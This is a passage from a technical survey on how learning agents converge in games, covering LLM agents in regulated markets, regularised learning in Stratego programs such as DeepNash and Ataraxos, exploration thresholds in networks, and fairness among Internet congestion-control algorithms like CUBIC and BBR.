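The versions differed much more when Kang measured how often they followed a particular cooperative equilibrium. The full procedure followed it at least 99.5% of the time in every game, and the other two versions never did. When agents had to learn their payoffs, the full procedure succeeded 73% to 79% of the time, and the others at most 15%.

These agents needed no extra training, but they needed a lot of help. Kang gave them a list of possible strategies, told them to expect the cooperative one, and used a separate program to simulate the results of each plan. Two copies of an agent with the same list and expectations are also much easier to coordinate than agents from different companies. Kang's first test also counted permanent mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma as a success.

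### When a new model changes the best rules

Even if agents converge, the equilibrium can move when a company releases a new model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied this in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, using data from about 80,000 simulated bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games between 13 language models. The data include each pair's payoffs under different market rules, such as the number of rounds and whether agents can send free-form messages.

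Shapira and colleagues used these payoffs to build a larger game in which two people each choose a model to act for them. A regulator predicts the equilibrium under each set of rules and picks the rules with the fairest or most efficient result. The researchers then added models one at a time and repeated the calculation, making more than 50,000 comparisons. After 43% to 53% of these additions, the regulator's earlier choice was no longer the best.

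Releasing a new model can help one player and hurt the other even if neither uses it. In one bargaining example with four available models, the fairest rules give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a fairness score of 1.00. Then a fifth model is released. Under the old rules, Alice would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that score 0.990. Neither player uses the new model under those rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. It accounted for up to about three in ten of the cases in which a release helped one player and hurt the other.

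Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining with a regulator that aimed for fairness, the share of cases showing the effect rose from 25% to 41%. The regulator had more combinations of rules and bans to choose from, so a model release had more ways to change which combination was best. The share eventually fell as the regulator was allowed to ban more models.

The 43% to 53% figure may overstate the problem because it counts every change in the best rules, however small the benefit of switching. In the example, keeping the old rules would have lowered fairness by only 0.014 compared with the new ones. Shapira and colleagues also calculated the equilibria instead of observing agents reach them, and their data come from a benchmark, not a working market. Still, a market operator that tests its rules on today's models would have reason to test them again after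 a major model release.

### One model advising many participants

A designer can also misjudge a market by treating every agent as a separate player. *Who Is Really Playing?*, by Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), considers providers that each advise many clients, who always follow the advice. Clients meet at random without knowing who advises the other side, and each provider tries to maximise its clients' total payoff.

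In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets −5 and a lone defector 0. Suppose one provider advises 90% of players and another advises 10%. The large provider's clients mostly meet one another, so it tells them to cooperate. The small provider's clients mostly meet those cooperators, so it tells its own clients to defect. This is the only equilibrium. The average payoff is

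large provider: 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3
small provider: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

If the players acted independently, everyone would defect and get −4. Shared advice makes both groups better off, but it also gives clients a reason to switch to the small provider. At a split of 70 to 30, the providers would still give the same advice, but the average payoffs would fall to −2.9 and −1.2.

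The effect of a provider's size depends on the game. When players earn more by choosing the same action as the majority, the larger provider's clients do better. If each provider advises players in only one role, such as only buyers or only sellers, shared advice adds no new equilibria to a single round of the game.

Shaki and colleagues prove that in repeated play, patient providers can sustain almost any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself. Cooperation is only one of these outcomes, so behaviour is hard to predict from the payoffs alone. The paper does not examine which outcome providers would learn to play. To forecast behaviour, an operator would at least need to know which agents share a model or an adviser.

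### Intervening when owners choose their agents

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that mediators influence which agents people deploy, before those agents interact. Deployment is itself a game in which the players are the agents' owners and their actions are choices of model, instructions and tools.

In one of their invented examples, two owners choose agents to bargain over a contract. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and owner 2 can also add a tool that looks up market prices. Each owner does better with the cheap model whatever the other does, and owner 2 gains slightly from the tool. In equilibrium, both use the cheap model, owner 2 adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, owner 1's payoff rises to 4.62 and owner 2's falls slightly to 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the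 highest possible in this example.

The platform may be able to charge a fee for the tool instead of banning it. Once owner 1 has chosen the cheap model, owner 2 gains only 0.05 by using the tool, so a fee of 0.06 would be enough to discourage its use. The fee would never be paid, because nobody would use the tool.

A mediator can also help owners coordinate. Suppose two owners must choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages. They get 5 and 3 if both choose language, 3 and 5 if both choose the structured format, and −2 each if they differ. If the mediator promises 8 to any owner who chooses language while the other does not, language becomes the better choice for each owner whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. To treat the owners equally, the mediator can instead toss a coin to decide which option to recommend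 to both, which gives each an average of 4 if they follow the recommendation.

These interventions require some control over what owners can deploy. A platform that sells access to models can change prices or block tools, but Madmon and Tennenholtz note that open-source systems often have no central authority to do this. The mediator also has to know the payoffs from each combination of agents. With two owners and ten possible agents, it would have to measure 100 combinations, and an eleventh agent would add 21 more.

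## Regularised learning in Stratego and in games prone to chaos

A designer who writes the agents' software can change how the agents learn without changing the payoffs. The usual change is regularisation, which adds a term that rewards randomness or penalises distance from a reference strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, even a little regularisation makes agents converge instead of cycling, and programs trained this way now beat the best human players of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. In other games, agents may need so much regularisation to converge that they hardly respond to their payoffs.

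### How randomness damps a cycle

Q-learning with softmax choice already contains a regularisation term. A player who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ) is maximising

expected payoff + τ × entropy,

where entropy, −Σ x ln x, is largest when the player uses all its actions equally often. The exploration rate τ, also called the temperature, is the inverse of the intensity of choice β.

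In matching pennies, let u and v again be the log-odds that Row and Column show heads, and p and q the probabilities. With very small steps, Q-learning follows

du/dt = 4q − 2 − τu
dv/dt = 2 − 4p − τv.

Without their last terms, these equations give the closed loops of exponential weights. The last terms pull both players back towards equal odds. Close to the equilibrium, 4q − 2 ≈ v and 4p − 2 ≈ u, so the equations become du/dt = v − τu and dv/dt = −u − τv, with eigenvalues −τ ± i. The imaginary part makes play circle the equilibrium once every 2π units of time, and the real part multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by e^(−2πτ) per lap. Play therefore spirals inwards for any positive τ. At τ = 0.1, each lap nearly halves the distance.

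Finite steps push play away from the equilibrium, so the damping has to be strong enough to overcome this. With learning rate η, play near the equilibrium converges if η is below 2τ/(1 + τ²), which is about 0.2 when τ = 0.1. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, each lap reduces the distance to the equilibrium by 27%, whereas it would grow without damping.

### The resting point moves

The pull towards equal odds is harmless in matching pennies because the equilibrium already has equal odds. If Row instead wins 3 rather than 1 when both coins show heads, then in the only Nash equilibrium each player shows heads a third of the time and Row wins 0.333 a round on average. With τ = 1, play settles with Row showing heads 47% of the time and Column 31%. Column could then gain another 0.25 a round by switching to always showing tails.

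This resting point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is the softmax response to the others' strategies. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, give an exact formula for how far it is from a Nash equilibrium. The most an agent could gain by switching is

τ × (entropy of its strategy + ln of its largest probability).

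The gain is zero if the agent uses all its actions equally, and otherwise depends on both τ and the strategy. In the example, reducing τ to 0.1 brings the probabilities of heads to 34.6% and 32.3%, and reduces Column's possible gain to 0.024. But play then spirals inwards only a tenth as fast, and converges only if the steps are smaller.

### Replacing the reference strategy

A designer can remove the bias without reducing τ. Each player's payoff now includes a penalty of τ × Σ x ln(x/r), where r is a reference strategy. The players learn until they settle, their strategies become the new references, and the process repeats. If the references are already a Nash equilibrium, the penalty is zero there and no player has a reason to change strategy.

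The table applies this to the game with the prize of 3, keeping τ at 1 and starting from equal odds. It gives the percentage of rounds in which each player shows heads.

| Solution | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6 | 31.1 |
| 2 | 36.9 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| 4 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 34.5 |
| 6 | 33.4 | 34.4 |
| 8 | 33.7 | 33.2 |

The individual percentages overshoot one third, but in a zero-sum game each solution is closer to the equilibrium than the last, as measured by relative entropy. However, the players must solve a series of games instead of one.

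### DeepNash and its successor

Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind used this procedure, which they called Regularised Nash Dynamics, to train a Stratego program named DeepNash. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible configurations, compared with 1,326 possible hands for a player in Texas hold'em poker. DeepNash learned by playing against itself, using neural networks to approximate the solution of each regularised game. DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, an online Stratego site.

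Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this ranking overstated DeepNash's strength. DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games that counted, but most strong players had left Gravon by then, and its opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including one to Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

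Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, which won 15 games against Niemeijer, drew 4 and lost 1. He played over three weeks and knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. In demonstration games at the 2025 World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 and lost 2. Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer works.

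| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training games | about 5.5 billion | about 160 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | less than $8,000 |

Ataraxos also uses regularisation, but it handles the bias differently. For moves, the reference strategy stays fixed. It picks a movable piece at random, then one of that piece's legal moves at random. The penalty for departing from it starts high and gradually falls, as does the learning rate for moves. Matching pennies shows why the two should fall together. When τ is small, a step size η of more than about 2τ makes play spiral outwards. When Sokota and colleagues lowered the penalty too slowly, the program's play stayed underdeveloped. When they lowered it too quickly, the program improved at first but then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

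Regularisation also matters when Ataraxos chooses a move. The program simulates possible continuations and then makes one more regularised update to its strategy for the current position. This search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty for departing from the trained strategy, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search exploited quirks in the program's own simulated play that other opponents did not share.

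Ataraxos plays the strategy its networks have at the end of training rather than an average over training, so it depends on convergence in the last iterate. Its results do not prove that this strategy is close to a Nash equilibrium. They also do not isolate the effect of regularisation, since Ataraxos has a faster simulator and a search procedure that DeepNash lacked. However, Sokota and colleagues found that keeping the penalty or the learning rate constant during training substantially changed Ataraxos's performance.

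### Learning from one's own payoffs alone

In the equations for matching pennies, players know the expected payoff of every action, but many agents see only the payoff of the action they took (bandit feedback). Even with bandit feedback, the error of average play under ordinary no-regret rules shrinks as t^(−1/2) after t rounds in two-player zero-sum games. However, the average is hard to compute when the strategies are neural networks.

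*The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that players' current strategies must converge more slowly than their average strategies. In its example, Column's equilibrium strategy is to play two actions with equal probability, and Row's depends on a small unknown number ε. When Column plays its equilibrium strategy, Row's two actions have the same expected payoff whatever ε is, so Row can learn about ε only while Column deviates from that strategy.

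If Column's distance from equilibrium shrinks as t^(−a), the information Row collects over t rounds grows as ε² × t^(1−2a), so Row cannot detect an ε smaller than about t^(−(1−2a)/2). The faster Column converges, the larger Row's error, and the two errors shrink at the same rate when a = 1/4. The players can do better on average by exploring boldly in a shrinking share of rounds and playing well in the rest. Their expected error then shrinks as t^(−1/3), although they play poorly in the rounds used for exploring.

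*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the slowdown disappears if the players can see each other's actions. Each player can then estimate the whole payoff table. The error is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching strategies. The last column omits constant and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

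| What each player sees | What must converge | Best rate | Rounds for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs | Average play | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Own payoffs | Current play, on average | t^(−1/3) | 1 million |
| Own payoffs | Current play, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 100 million |
| Own payoffs and opponent's actions | Current play, with high probability | t^(−1/2) | 10,000 |

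The methods that reach these rates have other drawbacks. One of the two methods in *The Harder Path* makes both players explore in the same rounds, using a random number that they share at the start, and it still has to calculate average strategies. The other needs no averages but uses strong regularisation, and the designer must know the number of rounds in advance to set the regularisation strength. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends the t^(−1/4) rate to games in which players choose points from a convex set instead of actions from a list.

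In the method Hait and colleagues propose, players change strategies only when the number of rounds has doubled. Each time, they solve a regularised version of the game they have estimated from the previous period. They would not adjust at all between roughly the millionth and the two-millionth round, which is a disadvantage if the payoffs change. An operator could speed up learning considerably by publishing everyone's actions. Hait and colleagues point out that companies often see their competitors' prices anyway, and bidders in advertising auctions can see the winning bid.

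### Enough exploration for any game

Outside zero-sum games, a little exploration may not stop agents from cycling, but enough of it always does. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, prove that continuous-time Q-learning converges to a single quantal response equilibrium, from any starting point, if every one of the N agents has

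τ > δ(N − 1).

The influence bound δ is the most that one agent can alter the payoff of any of another agent's actions by switching its own action. The limit grows with N because each of the other N − 1 agents can shift an agent's payoffs by up to δ, and the pull towards randomness must outweigh all these shifts combined. When it does, a measure of distance from the equilibrium falls continuously.

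Play converges under this condition, but agents respond very weakly to one another and barely pursue their goals. Even with τ at its lower limit, the other agents' combined choices can change an agent's odds between two actions by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Suppose there are ten agents, and one agent switching actions can change another's payoff from 0 to 1. Each agent then needs τ above 9, which makes it only about 12% more likely to choose an action that earns 1 than one that earns 0. With 100 agents, the difference is about 1%.

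The condition is sufficient but often much stronger than necessary. In matching pennies it requires τ above 2, although any positive τ works. Any positive τ also works in other zero-sum games, including networks of them, and in potential games with a concave potential.

### Networks with few neighbours

Agents in large systems often interact with only a few others. Hussain and colleagues show for network games that the required exploration then depends on the number of neighbours an agent has, rather than on the number of other agents, N − 1. An agent in a ring always has two neighbours, so the required exploration does not grow as more agents join.

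They also derive a condition that accounts for how far the agents' interests conflict. Let σ be the largest factor by which the matrix A + Bᵀ can stretch a vector, where A and B are the payoff tables of two neighbours. σ is zero if one agent's gain always equals the other's loss. When every link carries the same game, Q-learning converges if τ exceeds σ/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of connections. That eigenvalue is 2 for a ring, √(N − 1) for a star, in which one central agent is linked to all the others, and N − 1 when everyone is linked.

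The researchers tested two games. The first, the Sato game, is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie pays one player 0.01 and the other −0.05. Yuzuru Sato and colleagues showed in 2002 that two learners can behave chaotically in this game if they do not explore. These payoffs give σ = 0.04, though Hussain and colleagues report 0.05. The second game has σ = 2, and Lloyd Shapley showed that an early learning rule fails to converge in it. The table shows the exploration rates above which the theorem guarantees convergence.

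| Network | Sato, 15 agents | Sato, 50 agents | Shapley, 15 agents | Shapley, 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2 | 2 |
| Star | 0.07 | 0.14 | 3.7 | 7 |
| Fully connected | 0.28 | 0.98 | 14 | 49 |

In simulations, the lowest exploration rate at which play settled also stayed the same as the ring grew, and rose in proportion to the number of agents in the fully connected network. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024) found in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* that, in a 50-agent Sato network, a rate of about 0.3 was enough on a ring, while the fully connected network needed a much higher one. Measured thresholds can exceed the guaranteed ones because slow convergence can look like a failure to converge in a simulation of limited length.

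Hussain and Belardinelli also studied networks with random payoffs, using the method that Sanders and colleagues applied to games in which all agents interact with each other. The threshold again depended on the number of neighbours, not the total number of agents. Simulations with 50 actions per agent showed the same pattern.

The Chakraborty game shows how conservative the guarantees can be. Three agents form a ring, and each one's payoff depends on its own action and the previous agent's. An agent earns 7 for choosing the first action when the previous agent chose the second, and 8.5 for choosing the second when the previous agent chose the first. It earns 1 if both choose the first action and 0 if both choose the second. At low exploration rates, play cycled near the edges of the strategy space, while at higher rates it settled from every starting point tested. An earlier paper, *Stability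 of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023), gives σ as about 8.67, so the theorem requires an exploration rate τ above that. But the eigenvalues at the resting point show that a τ of 1.8 is enough for play to settle if it starts nearby.

### Earning more by never settling

Exploration can make agents converge but earn less. In another three-agent ring, each agent earns 1 for showing heads when the previous agent shows tails, 2 for showing tails when the previous agent shows heads, and nothing when the two coins match. In equilibrium, each agent shows heads a third of the time, and the three earn a total of 2 per round.

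Without exploration, play cycles through the six combinations in which the three coins are not all the same, moving ever closer to the edges of the strategy space. In each of these combinations, one agent earns 2, another earns 1 and the third earns nothing, for a total of 3. An exploration rate just above 0.36 makes the resting point stable, but the agents' total payoff there is only about 2.14.

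*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics* proves a more general result for games in which payoffs are sums over pairs of agents. If the agents' regret vanishes and their average strategies approach an equilibrium, their long-run total payoff is at least as high as in that equilibrium. This is because an agent with no regret earns at least what it would have earned by always playing its average strategy. Since payoffs add up over pairs, that strategy earns the same on average against the others' changing play as against their average strategies, and in the long run this is the equilibrium payoff.

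Hussain and colleagues also simulated 35 random games with groups of five and seven agents, each with five actions. On average, total payoffs fell as exploration increased, though not in every game. The theorem concerns only the long-run total, so all the agents can do worse than in equilibrium for a while. Chaotic routing causes losses even though average traffic matches the equilibrium. This does not contradict the theorem, because drivers who take large fixed steps keep having regret.

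### When some agents stop exploring

The convergence guarantees require every agent to explore enough, but an agent's owner may prefer to turn exploration off. In matching pennies, play can still converge if one player does this, but it cycles again if both do. When only one player explores, the real part of the eigenvalues changes from −τ to −τ/2, so play spirals inwards at half the speed, and the largest safe learning rate also falls by about half. With τ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the exploring player's damping only just cancels the outward drift caused by the finite steps.

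Self-interest can lead both players to stop exploring. In the version with the prize of 3, Row earns 0.315 a round when both players use τ = 1. If Row alone stops exploring, play settles at a different point, where Row earns 0.333. Column then loses nothing on average by stopping too, but if it does, play cycles again.

In the Chakraborty ring, stability depends on how many agents explore. When all three explore equally, the resting point is stable if their exploration rate τ is above 1.8. If one stops exploring, the other two need a rate above 2.9. If two stop, no exploration rate for the third makes the resting point stable.

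An operator that controls all the agents can instead lower their exploration rates gradually. Hussain and colleagues propose reducing the rate of whichever agent could currently gain most by switching strategy, letting play settle, and repeating until play no longer settles. The agents then use the last stable strategies. In 500 random games on rings of 15 agents, this brought play closer to a Nash equilibrium. The operator has to see every agent's strategy and set every agent's exploration rate, which would be difficult if the agents belonged to different companies.

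## Internet congestion control as a shared adjustment rule

Machines that belong to many different companies have followed common adjustment rules on the Internet for decades. Each computer decides for itself how fast to send data, and shared links become congested when too many computers send too fast. Since the late 1980s, most senders have sped up gradually and slowed down sharply when data went missing, although hardly anyone checks that they do.

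### The collapses of 1986

Data crosses the Internet in packets. When packets reach a router faster than the next link can carry them, the router holds them in a queue and discards any that do not fit. Under TCP, the main protocol for reliable delivery, the receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, and the sender resends any packet whose acknowledgement takes too long.

In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) traced much of the trouble to the way computers implemented TCP. As queues grew, acknowledgements came back later, so senders wrongly concluded that their packets were lost and sent them again, which made the queues longer still. The recommended timer for deciding when to resend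 could cope only with loads up to about 30%.

Their remedy included a new timer that tracked how much delays varied as well as their average. A new connection began with one packet in transit and doubled that number every round trip. After that, the sender increased its window, the number of packets it allows in transit at once, by one packet per round trip while nothing was lost, and halved it after a loss.

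Jacobson and Karels took this last rule from Raj Jain of the Digital Equipment Corporation, whose version required every router to mark packets when it was overloaded. They used lost packets as the signal instead. Existing networks already provided that signal, so only the senders' software had to change, and they put the change into Berkeley Unix.

A test compared the old and new software on four pairs of machines that shared one slow link. Under the old software, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats, and about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. One connection got 8 kilobytes per second and another got 0.5. Under the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, and no capacity was wasted. Two connections got 8 kilobytes per second, and the other two got 4.5 because their receivers used older software that delayed its acknowledgements.

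### Why adding and halving evens out the shares

Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, explained why senders end up with equal shares when they raise their rates by a fixed amount and cut them by a fixed fraction. Suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 10 and start at rates of 7 and 1. Each adds 1 per round, and both halve their rates after a round in which the total exceeds 10. The additions leave the gap between their rates unchanged, while each halving cuts it in half, so the rates approach equality.

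| Round | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 12 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 3.38 | 2.63 | 6 | 0.75 |

Adding the same amount to both rates does not change the gap between them, but halving both rates halves the gap. The gap falls from 6 to 3 to 1.5 and keeps shrinking towards zero, so the shares converge. The rates keep cycling, and their total repeats the sequence 6, 8, 10, 12. On average, the link carries 8.5 of its 10 units if it discards the excess.

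If the senders added a fixed amount and later subtracted a fixed amount, their rates would not become equal, because the gap would stay at 6. If they multiplied their rates for both increases and decreases, sender 1 would always send seven times as much as sender 2. Chiu and Jain proved that, among linear rules that use only the sender's own rate and a yes-or-no overload signal, the decrease must be proportional to the current rate and the increase must include a fixed amount. The shares even out fastest when the increase is only a fixed amount. Larger steps bring the total to its target sooner but make it swing more widely.

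The rule is uncoupled, since no sender needs to know what the others want or how many there are. The proof assumes that every sender gets the same signal at the same moment and reacts before the next one. Chiu and Jain noted that convergence is no longer guaranteed if some senders receive the signal much later than others, as happens on any real network.

### The total that senders jointly maximise

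In the late 1990s, Frank Kelly and Steven Low, working with different colleagues, found a more general reason for stability. Each sender can follow its own rule and the network can still move towards the maximum of a single function, much as drivers who face tolls lower a potential function.

Take a sender with rate x and round-trip time T, so that its window is xT packets. In each unit of time, acknowledgements add about 1/T to the window. If a small fraction p of packets is lost, there are px losses, and each cuts the window by xT/2. The two effects balance when

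x = (1/T) × √(2/p).

At a loss rate of 2%, for example, the sender averages 10 packets per round trip. The same condition can be written as p = 2/(xT)², and the right-hand side is the slope of the function

U(x) = −2/(xT²).

Each sender acts as if it gets a benefit U(x) from its rate x and incurs a penalty p for each packet. It speeds up when the extra benefit of a higher rate exceeds the penalty and slows down when it is smaller. If the loss rate on each link rises with traffic, the sum of all the senders' benefits, minus a congestion penalty for each link, keeps rising until the rates stop changing. The rates can settle at only one point because each benefit curve flattens as the rate grows.

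This sum follows from the adjustment rule, and nobody chose it as a goal for the Internet. The rule favours connections with short round trips. At the same loss rate, two senders get equal rates only if their round-trip times are equal, and a sender with a round trip of 20 milliseconds gets ten times the rate of one with a round trip of 200 milliseconds.

Delay can also undo the convergence, because senders then react to congestion that may have passed. Suppose a small deviation from the resting point would shrink at a rate g if feedback were instant. With a delay of T, it dies away only if gT is below π/2 (about 1.57), so a delay of a tenth of a second requires g to be below about 16 per second. TCP is partly protected because its senders adjust once per round trip, so a longer delay slows their adjustments. But Low and colleagues later found that when routers use a common scheme that discards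 packets before the queue is full, Jacobson's rule can still become unstable as delay or link capacity grows.

### Why senders complied

The rule isn't an equilibrium for selfish senders. If sender 1 in the example stays at 8 instead of halving, sender 2 keeps backing off and ends up alternating between about 1 and 2. Jacobson and Karels knew that endpoint software could keep traffic within capacity but could not ensure fair sharing. They thought only routers had enough information to do that.

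Most Internet providers still just forward packets in order of arrival. In *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, Philip, Seshan and colleagues discuss why senders have mostly followed the congestion control rule anyway. The rule came built into operating systems, and for years almost every sender used some version of it. Sending too fast also hurts the sender, through lost packets and long queues. A company that opens several connections at once wants them to share a link evenly. Large companies have reputations to protect, and each has reason to hold back as long as its competitors do. This last motive resembles cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, although Philip and colleagues infer it from what companies do, without direct evidence.

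A company with less to lose may behave differently. Philip and colleagues report that the file-sharing service Mega takes far more than its share of the links it uses. They put the share left to competing services at as little as 16% of a fair one in one place, and often below 10% in another. This is partly because Mega opens several connections to transfer one file. A service with four connections gets about 80% of a link it shares with a single rival connection, even if all five follow the rule exactly, because the rule limits each connection but not how many a company opens.

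### How one rule replaces another

CUBIC is the main successor to New Reno, a version of Jacobson's rule that is no longer the most common. After a loss, CUBIC cuts the window to 70% and then increases it along a cubic curve, which rises quickly, flattens near the window size at which the loss occurred, and then steepens again. CUBIC recovers from losses much faster on fast, long-distance links. With a window of 1,000 packets and a round trip of 0.1 seconds, recovery takes about 9 seconds with CUBIC and about 50 with New Reno.

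*Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) argues that CUBIC spread partly because it took capacity from New Reno, which left operators who cared about speed little choice but to switch. Vegas, an earlier proposal, kept delays low and shared links evenly with other Vegas connections, but it lost out badly to the existing rule whenever they shared a link, and operators abandoned it. In both cases, voluntary adoption favored the rule that took more capacity when the two competed.

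### Google's rule and the fixed 40%

In 2016 Google introduced BBR, which estimates the available capacity and the delay of an empty path instead of waiting for packet losses. It sends at the estimated capacity, but for one round trip in eight it sends 25% faster to see whether more is available. The first version largely ignored lost packets. Google soon made BBR the default for YouTube.

In Google's early tests, one BBR flow (a stream of packets) competing with one CUBIC flow took about 40% of the link, which appeared to leave CUBIC more than an equal share. In 2019, Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues reported in *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* that a single BBR flow also takes about 40% when it competes with as many as 16 others. That leaves each of the 16 with less than 4%, when an equal share would be 5.9%.

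Their explanation turns on a safety limit in BBR, which caps the packets in transit at twice the estimated rate times the estimated delay of an empty path. Suppose the router's queue is long and always full, with q packets in it, and the link carries c packets per second. If the other flows hold a fraction p of the queue, they get the same fraction of the capacity, and BBR gets (1 − p)c. Every 10 seconds, BBR almost stops sending so that it can measure the delay without its own packets in the way. But the other flows' packets are still in the queue and take pq/c seconds to clear, so BBR overestimates the delay. The cap becomes

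2 × (1 − p)c × pq/c = 2p(1 − p)q.

BBR takes share from the other flows until its (1 − p)q packets reach this cap, which happens at p = ½ however many other flows there are. BBR also pauses to measure the delay, which reduces its share from half to roughly 40%.

The flaw came from a part of the design that Google had added as a precaution, and no test with one competitor could have revealed it. Philip and colleagues describe the unfairness as accidental. Google responded to the criticism, and to some bad press, with a second version that reacts to packet loss.

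### Why a mixture may last

Mishra and colleagues asked whether BBR would replace CUBIC the way CUBIC had replaced New Reno. They modeled the choice between algorithms as a game in which each website picks the one that gives it more throughput.

Suppose, for simplicity, that ten flows share a link of 100 megabits per second and that the BBR flows together always take 40. A lone BBR flow gets 40 and each of the nine CUBIC flows gets 6.7, so a CUBIC flow would gain by switching to BBR. With four BBR flows, every flow gets 10. From there, a CUBIC flow that switched to BBR would get 8, and a BBR flow that switched to CUBIC would get 8.6. No flow gains by switching, so this mixture is a Nash equilibrium.

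Their own model lets BBR's combined share vary with the queue and the mix of flows. They checked it by testing every split between the two algorithms with up to 50 flows. They found stable mixtures for most queue sizes, with more CUBIC flows where queues were longer. When round-trip times differed, the flows with the shortest times stayed with CUBIC. BBR's second version also produced mixtures, with a larger share of CUBIC.

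Mishra and colleagues criticised Ware's model for assuming that the queue is always full, and found its predictions at least 30% off in their two-flow tests with shorter queues. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *BBR’s Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, later found the same model accurate against a single competing flow. Run length may explain some of the disagreement, because BBR can take minutes to reach its final share when queues are long. Mishra's runs lasted two minutes, while Sarpkaya's lasted over sixteen.

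The prediction of a lasting mixture is plausible but narrow. It covers only long transfers and two algorithms, and it assumes that websites choose an algorithm mainly for its throughput. A company that serves video or calls may care more about interruptions, and Google, which develops BBR, has its own reasons to use it.

### The newest version, and how much traffic uses it

The usual estimate that BBR carries more than 40% of Internet traffic dates from late 2019, though Sarpkaya and colleagues still cited it in 2025. Google released BBRv3 in 2023. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues report in *Promises and Potential of BBRv3* that Google uses it for traffic between its own data centres and for public traffic from google.com.

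Zeynali and colleagues ran each version of BBR against CUBIC on a 100 Mbps link with a 100 ms round-trip time and a short queue. The table shows the percentage of the traffic that one BBR flow took.

| | Against one CUBIC flow | Against five CUBIC flows |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 50 | 17 |
| First version | 85 | 79 |
| Second version | 35 | 22 |
| Third version | 89 | 62 |

BBRv2 had largely fixed the problem, but BBRv3 brought much of it back. BBRv3 flows also shared bandwidth poorly with one another when their round-trip times differed. In one test with a long queue, a flow that joined 15 seconds after another BBRv3 flow took more than four minutes to get an equal share.

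Sarpkaya and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their tests, BBRv3 took close to its fair share when queues were short, and less than its share against CUBIC when queues were long. They think the difference comes from the round-trip times, which were 30 to 40 milliseconds in their tests. At 100 milliseconds, CUBIC takes longer to recover from each loss, and BBRv3 can use the capacity in the meantime. No experiment has isolated this effect, but the two sets of results show that tests on one network cannot settle whether an algorithm is fair.

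### What RFC 9743 asks for

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, published new guidance on such algorithms in March 2025. RFC 9743, Duke and Fairhurst's *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, replaces guidance from 2007.

The IETF must first consider how a congestion control algorithm behaves when every flow on a link uses it. The algorithm should back off almost completely under severe congestion, avoid long queues and heavy losses, and share capacity reasonably among its own flows. The first version of BBR failed the test on losses because several BBR flows on a link with a short queue caused steady losses.

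The developers must also test the algorithm in competition with existing standard algorithms and assess whether it could starve other flows. Harm to those flows includes added delay and packet loss as well as lost capacity. The developers must assess the effects on both short and long transfers, and should consider how the algorithm interacts with widely used video and voice software, although many of those programs have no complete public description.

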